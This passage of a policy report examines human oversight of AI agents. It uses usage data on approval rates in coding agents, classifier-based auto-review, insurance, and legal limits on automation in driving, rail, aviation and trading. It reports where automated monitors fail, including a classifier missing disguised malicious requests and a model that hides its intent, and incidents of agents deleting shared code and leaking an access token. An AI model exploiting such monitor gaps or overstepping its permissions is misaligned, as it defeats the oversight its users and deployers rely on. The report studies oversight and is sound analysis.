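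Evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Polish doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they became used to AI. A Norwegian trial did not find such a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, although several of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase.

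The Norwegian result is reassuring about tools that assist people while they work. All 13 doctors still handled the instrument and inspected the bowel themselves, so they kept practising the skill. A clerk who only approves an agent's payments gets no practice at matching invoices, and neither study measured how that kind of role affects a person's judgement.

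## How deployed agents are supervised and insured

Companies that sell agents have records of how customers supervise them over months of real work. Customers can often switch off the agents' checkpoints, so the records indicate how much supervision people choose when no law requires it. The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026.

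### Less approval, more interruption

Much of the study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked the user by default before each file change or command, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Some of that increase may be because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

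Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But an interruption prevents a harmful action only if someone is watching when it happens, and these users were mostly managing the quality of the work. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

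The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' trust and the product's design also affect how long an agent works alone. If so, a law could change agents' autonomy without changing the models.

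*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had the company's agent, Codex, running for 2.5 hours on a day in June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. In one week, 28.6% of employees had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two running at once.

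Johnston and colleagues measured how long agents ran, not how closely people supervised them, but a person with five agents cannot watch each of them continuously. They also found that the share of individual users who delegated a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. That figure is less reliable than the running times. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that an AI model estimated the task lengths, using a 0.1% sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data.

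### What people do with approval requests

Users who keep the checkpoints rarely refuse a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

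Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Some products already ask for approval at this stage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. People would probably make more real decisions under a law that required them to approve plans than under one that required them to approve every command, but approving a plan would not stop an agent from departing from it halfway through.

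Many users stop their agents from asking for permission. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizeable minority let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" without asking, which is enough to run almost any program.

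*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. These reports cannot establish how often automatic approval causes trouble, because people seldom report the sessions that go well.

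For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were fairly comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, administrator privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked also depended on their trust in the agent and on time pressure. A legally required check before deletions would therefore match what many users already want, but time pressure could still make it less effective.

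Some practitioners instead review the result afterwards. This can work well in programming, where people can test code before releasing it, but the review can also lapse. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found code changes written partly by AI were accepted faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone.

Anthropic has broader but less detailed data on agents that other companies build with its models. It had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 individual actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex. The true rates of human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. But a customer may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

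Since only 0.8% of the sampled actions were irreversible, a law that required human approval for those actions alone would interrupt these agents fewer than once in 100 actions. People would have far less to review than if they approved every action, and the agents would keep most of their autonomy. The share could be higher in other kinds of work. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change, while a customer service agent may spend all day sending emails, which usually cannot be undone.

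### How much autonomy products offer

Outside programming, many companies have supervised their agents closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilots, in fields such as banking, corporate services and health care. One company interviewed uses an agent to prepare clinicians' requests for insurance approval. In 68% of the systems analysed, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents that served outside customers typically assisted an expert, who checked the final output.

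This is the best evidence that modular deployment, or something close to it, can persist without a legal requirement. Pan and colleagues found that companies deliberately gave up some capability in exchange for control, mainly because they could not otherwise make agents reliable enough. That reason weakens as agents improve, and the survey ended in October 2025. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events about agents, so the 68% figure may not hold for companies in general.

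*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and graded them on the five-level scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang. It examined what the products allow, which can differ from what customers do with them.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | Often after each turn; some coding agents ask before changing files or running commands |
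| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 and 5 | Some ask before logins and payments; two offer little chance to step in |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 and 2 during design, often 3 to 5 in use | Mostly when the customer sets the agent up |

The business products are the most relevant to an accounts department. A customer of HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, creates an agent by filling in a template. By default, the agent's actions need approval, but the customer can let it run in the background without approval whenever a record changes. The company deploying the agent therefore decides whether anyone must approve its actions.

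Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four whose agents could run autonomously documented no way to do either: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business products let the customer stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment, but not stop a single run. For 12 products, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. An overseer with such limited controls and monitoring would struggle to do what Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes.

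Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so where an entry is missing, the button may exist but be poorly documented. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four gave substantive comments. They included only products with at least level 2 autonomy, which leaves out the many simple AI tools that never act alone.

### Software takes over the approving

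The Index's description of coding agents went out of date within months. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an option to have a separate AI model, called a classifier, review actions instead of the user. On 14 August this became the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, which many people use for work other than programming.

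Codex gained a similar automated reviewer in April. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed the user's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user made three decisions instead of 720.

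Both companies argue that this is safer than what people were doing. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The short experiments on human overseers could not have detected a decline this steep.

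Human approval looks even less useful as a second check after the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. If a person had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89% to about 89.6%. For a company, so small an improvement would rarely justify the cost of human review.

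The comparison has weaknesses, though. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic designed the test of its own product. Its data from real use are also hard to interpret, because users chose which mode to use and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

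In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison's example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package, which steals data, before running some tests. The request looks like ordinary programming, so it is unclear how any classifier would recognise it as malicious.

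Anthropic itself found a higher error rate on real mistakes than on the planted commands. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The company concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for somebody who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI warns that its reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because a harmful request may look harmless.

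People still approve some actions in these products. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the user must still approve any other application on their computer before Codex can operate it. OpenAI introduced automated review as an alternative to Codex's default mode, in which the user approves actions outside the sandbox. Anthropic has gone further and made having one AI system supervise another the default for most individuals and small teams.

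Companies may respond to incidents by adding automated review or human review. Anthropic added automated review with the classifier, citing incidents from its own log such as an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token. Amazon's cloud division added a human check after an outage in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro. It made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon blamed the outage on badly configured permissions rather than AI. The new rule limits what an engineer's agent can reach but doesn't require a person to approve each step.

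### What insurers cover

Uncertain liability weakens the pressure to supervise agents well. Insurance could restore some of that pressure, but only if insurers can tell well-supervised agents from badly supervised ones.

Deployed agents are difficult to insure at present. Li, an actuary, describes the price of the risk as unsettled in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and they often leave too thin a record to establish what happened. An insurer can estimate the risk of a warehouse fire from the history of many similar warehouses, but it has no comparable history for agents.

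It may not be obvious which insurance policy should pay. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an agent leaks its own login details while using an outside service, which would fall under cyber insurance. In another, an agent working for a claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. That would fall under professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. In a third, an agent reveals information about its owner's clients while coordinating a task with another agent, and both kinds of policy might apply.

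Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that stop general liability policies from covering harm arising from generative AI. For some professional and directors' liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. If the hotel in the florist's case had a policy with such an exclusion, it might have to pay for her deleted folder with its own money.

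Such an exclusion gives a company a reason to use less AI, or to use it more carefully, since the company now bears the loss. But it does not specifically reward human approval, because a hotel whose clerk checked every deletion would lose its cover just like one whose agent ran unsupervised all night. To limit autonomy, an insurer would have to write the exclusion more narrowly, for example by excluding only transfers that no person had approved.

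Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. This type of cover depends on how accurate the system was when the insurer assessed it. A chatbot that answers customers on its own can qualify if it is accurate enough, so the cover may make a company more willing to leave the system unsupervised.

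The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup also launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits of agents against its own standard. This is closer to the arrangement Weil proposed, in which the insurer acts much like a licensing body. Auditors could check whether an agent waits for approval before it moves money, and the insurer could charge less for agents that do.

Evidence is lacking that any insurer makes price or cover depend on human approval. Li gives no example of such a policy, and no count of policies or customers. Product launches do not show how many companies have bought the cover, or whether buyers supervise their agents differently from other companies. Insurers may also negotiate such terms privately with large customers. The public evidence shows that insurers have begun to exclude AI from cover and to test it, but not that they have limited its autonomy.

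### Whether law or insurance has changed deployers' choices

The usage records suggest that people decide how much autonomy to allow agents for commercial and practical reasons. Companies in the survey by Pan and colleagues limited agents to a few steps to keep them reliable. Software developers stopped approving commands because the requests were tiresome. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, says that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel, and describes how three of Anthropic's customers replaced this review. None of these accounts presents a legal duty or an insurer's condition as the deciding factor.

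Data from coding products is unlikely to show the law limiting agents' autonomy, because the EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover software development and have not yet begun. The laws that already reserve decisions for people, such as California's rule on denying health care, apply to fields that barely appear in the published data. A California health insurer may well have kept a physician in charge because of that law, but this would not appear in the records of Claude Code or Codex.

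The companies that publish the data also have an interest in what it shows. The Next Web points out that every figure on the growth of Codex comes from OpenAI, which sells it. Anthropic uses its own study to argue that a legal requirement to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The approval rates and the test with 1,053 people support that view for routine programming commands. They offer much less support for dropping approval of large payments or medical decisions, where requests are fewer, the consequences are easier to understand and the person asked may be an expert.

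Anthropic's rollout of automated review suggests that organisations can slow autonomy down. In August the company made automated review the default for individuals and small teams, but at first left it optional for large businesses so that their administrators had time to examine it. Administrators can also switch it off for everyone. Their caution might reflect legal advice, an insurer's questions or ordinary concern about security, and the published figures do not separate these reasons.

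Comparing the same product under different rules would give better evidence. From December 2027, employers in Europe that use an agent to rank job applicants will have to assign trained people to oversee it, while many employers elsewhere will not. If the European agents then wait for a person's decision more often than the same agents elsewhere, and recruiters sometimes overrule them, the law will have measurably reduced their autonomy.

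## What happened when other industries had automation limited by law

That comparison cannot begin before the end of 2027, but governments have already restricted automation on roads, railways and airliners and in stock markets, in some cases for decades. The records from these industries show how officials enforced the limits, what the limits cost, how long they lasted and why governments loosened them.

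### Self-driving cars

Laws on self-driving cars draw on a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within set conditions, such as one city, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere. Several proposed scales for AI agents borrow from this scale.

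California allows driverless cars but requires companies to introduce them in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. Since April 2026, a light vehicle has had to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and the manufacturer must document why the vehicle is safe. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

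Some people still drive or assist the cars remotely. The company must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), remote drivers need a special permit, while remote assistants, who help a car without driving it, need only a driver's licence.

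The permits let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stop a company from running driverless cars. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024. The DMV can now also limit the size of a company's fleet, how fast its cars go, or the areas and weather they drive in, without suspending its permits.

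Germany loosened its law on automated driving in two steps. A 2017 amendment let drivers turn their attention from the road while the car drove, provided they stayed alert enough to take over. In 2021 Germany allowed level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas, under a "technical supervisor" who can be elsewhere. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The law requires this human checkpoint only for exceptions, and the supervisor need not watch the vehicle the rest of the time.

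Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes two kinds of self-driving feature. One needs a "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. The other can operate with nobody on board, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey. It will be a crime to run a vehicle without a person able to control it, unless it is authorised to drive itself under a licensed operator. The maximum sentence will be two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Of the laws in these four industries, this one comes closest to making unsupervised autonomy an offence in itself.

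Most of the scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has yet to start. Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In June the government published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles it will use to decide which vehicles to authorise. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS says it expects the full system in the second half of 2027. Nobody can know whether the criminal penalties deter anyone until the full system is in place.

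### Who took the blame in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and done too little to keep the remaining operator attentive.

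Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death of a pedestrian struck by one of its self-driving test cars in 2018. A year later they charged the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over a machine can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This can happen even when the operator is partly at fault. Vasquez should have been watching the road, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

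A law that requires human approval of an AI agent's actions could create many jobs in which a person takes the blame for the agent's mistakes. A company that has a clerk approve an agent's payments complies with the law and can also blame the clerk when a payment is wrong. If the clerk takes most of the blame, the company has less reason to improve the agent or to give the clerk enough time to check the payments.

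Under British law, the user-in-charge of an authorised car commits no offence through the way the car drives while it is driving itself. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the set time for doing so runs out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or self-driving outside the authorised conditions that the person made possible by tampering with the car. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it applies only to authorised vehicles and the Vasquez car was a prototype on test. A similar rule for AI agents could protect an employee who approved an action on a screen that hid the problem.

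### Human operators in heavy trucks

California excluded autonomous trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more from its first testing rules in 2014 and kept them off its roads for about 12 years. This ban was the simplest limit on autonomy in any of the four industries, and it was easy to enforce because people would notice a truck with no driver.

When California's DMV began considering permits for autonomous heavy trucks, the Teamsters union sought a law to keep a person in the cab. The resulting bill, AB 316 of 2023 (unrelated to the later AI law of the same number), would have required human safety drivers for at least five years. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* reports that it passed the state Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck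 safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023), highway safety advocates supported the bill, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it.

Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. In his veto message, reproduced on the California Air Resources Board's page *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), he pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had already authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the harm to the state, which was home to several of the companies developing the technology but had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. In April 2026 the DMV ended the ban, and it now requires a human driver only for the first stage of testing. A heavy truck must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before its manufacturer can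 apply for commercial use.

Congress has considered a narrower requirement. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the BUILD America 250 Act would require a person on board an automated commercial vehicle only if it carried hazardous materials or mainly children, or if it was a level 3 truck, which needs someone ready to take over. Existing federal power to override state truck safety laws would also apply to automated trucks. A separate bill, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), specifically targets state laws that require a human occupant.

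The BUILD America bill would also set rules for remote supervision of trucks. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States, and the hours they spent monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving time. A committee would recommend how many trucks one person could safely supervise. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, but Transportation For America's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) reported in November that the full House had not voted on it and probably would not before the new Congress.

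A federal rule from the 1970s unintentionally restricted driverless trucks. The Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the rule requires the driver of a stopped truck to get out and place warning triangles on the road, which is impossible if nobody is on board. The Transportation Department recently granted a temporary waiver that allows warning lights on the cab instead. Laws written for people can therefore slow automation without anyone intending it, but an agency can quickly waive such a rule once an industry asks.

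### Two people on a freight train

American freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, as technology took over parts of the work. Some states had tried to prevent this. Arkansas required six people on many freight trains from 1907, and the US Supreme Court upheld its crew laws as late as 1968, although the railroads argued that firemen had nothing useful to do on diesel engines.

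US federal interest in a minimum train crew began after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) ordered a review of crew sizes the next month and proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It abandoned the proposal in 2019, under the first Trump administration, and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A court struck down that decision in 2021. The FRA then revived the proposal, and a final rule took effect in June 2024.

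The rule has many exceptions. Small railroads can keep established one-person crews, and can start new ones on trains without hazardous materials if they notify the FRA and adopt safety measures. One such measure is an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the driver stops responding. The largest railroads must apply for approval and show that one person would be at least as safe as two. The public gets 60 days to comment on each application.

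In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The main dispute was over how much evidence a regulator needs before it limits automation. The FRA had no statistics showing that two people were safer than one. It relied on research into how crews divide their attention, on the growing length of trains, and on accounts from railway workers. One former driver described a child on the track who ignored the horn and bell until the conductor ran out onto the front of the engine.

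Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, calling this evidence inadequate. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Quebec disaster, and the FRA had not identified any accident that a second crew member would have prevented. The majority replied that major rail accidents are rare but catastrophic and, citing an earlier judgment, held that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent one.

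The rule's cost is also disputed. The FRA estimated it at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for obtaining and keeping exemptions, compared with up to $27.7 million for the 2016 version. The FRA left out the second crew member's wages, reasoning that the largest railroads already used two-person crews. The railroads objected that they would have moved to one-person crews without the rule. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court gave these predicted labour costs less weight partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews.

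Politics has changed the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule on two-person train crews more than new evidence has. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that the FRA administrator who withdrew the first proposal cited a study commissioned by the railroads' trade association. About 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 comments on the revived proposal supported it, and a rail union joined the court case to defend the rule. The second Trump administration also defended the rule, and the rail union BLET gave the administration "full credit" for doing so.

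### Two pilots in an airliner

European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners, and American airlines have a similar minimum. These rules don't limit how much the autopilot may do, and software flies the aircraft for most of a long journey. Airlines can't save on salaries by automating more of the flight, but they still get other benefits, such as precision and lower fuel use.

Airliners once had a third cockpit crew member, the flight engineer. In the mid-1960s, American regulators stopped automatically requiring one on heavy airliners. Pilots' unions argued that a new generation of jets still needed a crew of three, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly them safely. The unions lost the third position after manufacturers had redesigned the cockpit so that two people could manage the workload.

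Manufacturers have since proposed going further. Under their plan, according to an EASA report, one pilot would fly for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and airlines could save a lot on wages by carrying fewer of them.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether airliners could fly safely with one pilot at the controls during cruise. In September 2024, researchers tested crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, measuring their workload, their awareness of the situation and their decisions when something failed, according to another EASA report. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two.

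Several of the reasons for keeping two pilots in the cockpit concern the pilot rather than the aircraft. A pilot alone might fall ill or fall asleep, and a colleague who has just woken up thinks slowly for a while. Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions, and even toilet breaks would be a problem. EASA now intends to develop better monitoring and workload aids for two-pilot cockpits, and would reconsider the rule only if experience there proved their benefit. FLYER quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as welcoming the result. The two-pilot rule is secure for now, but better technology could reopen the question, as it did for the flight engineer.

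### Automated trading

Stock markets instead rely on automatic checks, because a person cannot approve thousands of orders a second. In the 2000s, some American brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with its market access rule, adopted in 2010. A broker must have automatic controls that block any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

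The SEC's market access rule did not prevent a well-known trading failure at Knight Capital in 2012. In late July, the firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers. When trading with the software began on 1 August, the eighth server still ran old code, which sent more than four million orders into the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small ones. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate controls and fined it $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight already had a strong financial incentive to avoid such a loss, so the problem was poor engineering.

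The EU has had more detailed requirements since January 2018. A trading firm must test its algorithms, tell its regulator that it uses them, and cap the price, value and number of its orders. It must have a kill switch that can cancel all outstanding orders at once. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that reach them within five seconds. After an algorithm repeats a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

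This last requirement calls for a human check once a machine has done a certain amount alone. It resembles Osogami's proposal to regulate agents by their sequences of actions. It has worked in a fast-moving industry because each firm sets the threshold to suit its strategy, though this also lets a firm set it high.

An error at Citigroup in London shows why automatic limits can be more reliable than warnings. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings without scrolling. The rest of the order went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

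Trading rules have lasted because computers do most of the checking and firms keep the advantage of speed. The rules reduce the damage a machine can do, but they have not kept people doing the trading or divided it into short tasks that people direct.

### What the lasting limits had in common

Five conditions seem likely to help a legal limit on automation last: physical danger, few licensed operators, breaches that are easy to see, organised workers who defend the limit, and a regulator that can stop operations.

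| Condition | Heavy trucks in California | Freight trains | Airliners | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few licensed operators | Yes | A few large railroads, hundreds of small ones | Yes | Yes, brokers and trading firms |
| Visible breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in trading records |
| Organised workers | Teamsters | Rail unions | Pilots' unions | No |
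| Power to stop operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Ended after about 12 years | In force since 2024 | In force for decades | In force since 2011 in the US and 2018 in the EU |

These conditions do not fully explain the results. California's truck ban met all five and still ended, while the trading rules have lasted even though they address no physical danger and no union backs them. What a rule cost companies, and whether they could avoid it by moving, helps explain the difference. The truck ban removed the entire benefit of a driverless truck, and companies could get that benefit by moving to Texas. The trading rules cost firms little. The train rule mostly preserved what the largest railroads were already doing, and an airline could not escape the two-pilot minimum by moving between Europe and the United States.

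AI agents in offices meet few of the five conditions. An agent that pays invoices can lose money but can't cause a crash, and legislators tend to react more strongly to deaths than to financial losses. Agents that control medical devices or power grids are more like trains and aircraft because their failures can kill people, so limits on them are more likely to last.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, but almost any company can deploy an agent without a licence. Breaches of oversight rules are also hard to see. A bystander can notice an empty truck cab, and cabin crew would notice a missing co-pilot, but a clerk who carelessly approves a payment leaves no such visible sign.

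Organised support for limiting AI is also weaker. Rail unions had members on every large railroad and could argue for jobs and safety together, while most bookkeepers and programmers have no comparable union. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023, but in a contract with the studios rather than in a law. Doctors and therapists have professional bodies and licences to defend, which may help explain why California and Illinois have reserved some medical and therapy decisions for people.

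Stopping an agent is sometimes easier than grounding an aircraft. If the agent runs on a model that a developer hosts, the developer can cut off access within minutes. European authorities will also be able to order unlawful high-risk systems off the market. But shutting down a widely used model would interrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, so a regulator would hesitate. The developer also can't cut off access to an open-weight model that a company runs on its own computers.

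It also matters who has to prove that automation is safe. Trains and cockpits already had people in them, and regulators required anyone who wanted to remove those people to show that safety would not suffer, so EASA did not have to prove that flying with one pilot was dangerous. With office agents, companies have often removed the human approver before any legislature has acted, as Anthropic did for most individual users of its coding agent in August 2026. A legislature that now wanted to restore human approval would have to justify the expense of changing an established practice. It would be in a stronger position in fields where people still make the decisions.

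### Whether the cases transfer to software

One argument against using these industries as a guide is that their automated tasks are narrow. A car only has to drive, and officials can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. An AI agent might both reconcile accounts and write software, and few employers know how often their staff make mistakes at either. Regulators would therefore have no reliable human error rate to use in a rule that an agent must be "as safe as" a person.

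Agents can also be harder to stop safely than vehicles. A self-driving car in difficulty can usually pull over, and a train can brake, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Interface bases its liability scale for agents on British vehicle law, but acknowledges that vehicles have a physical form and a narrower scope. It adds that some harms from agents are immaterial or emerge only over time, and that people may not know an agent was involved.

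These objections are strong against copying a crew rule or a mileage test, but weaker against copying the trading rules, which govern software that acts faster than people can follow and causes purely financial harm. The trading rules work without a definition of autonomy or any measure of human performance. They apply at the broker's connection to the exchange, which every order must pass through, and a broker that breaks them can lose its licence.

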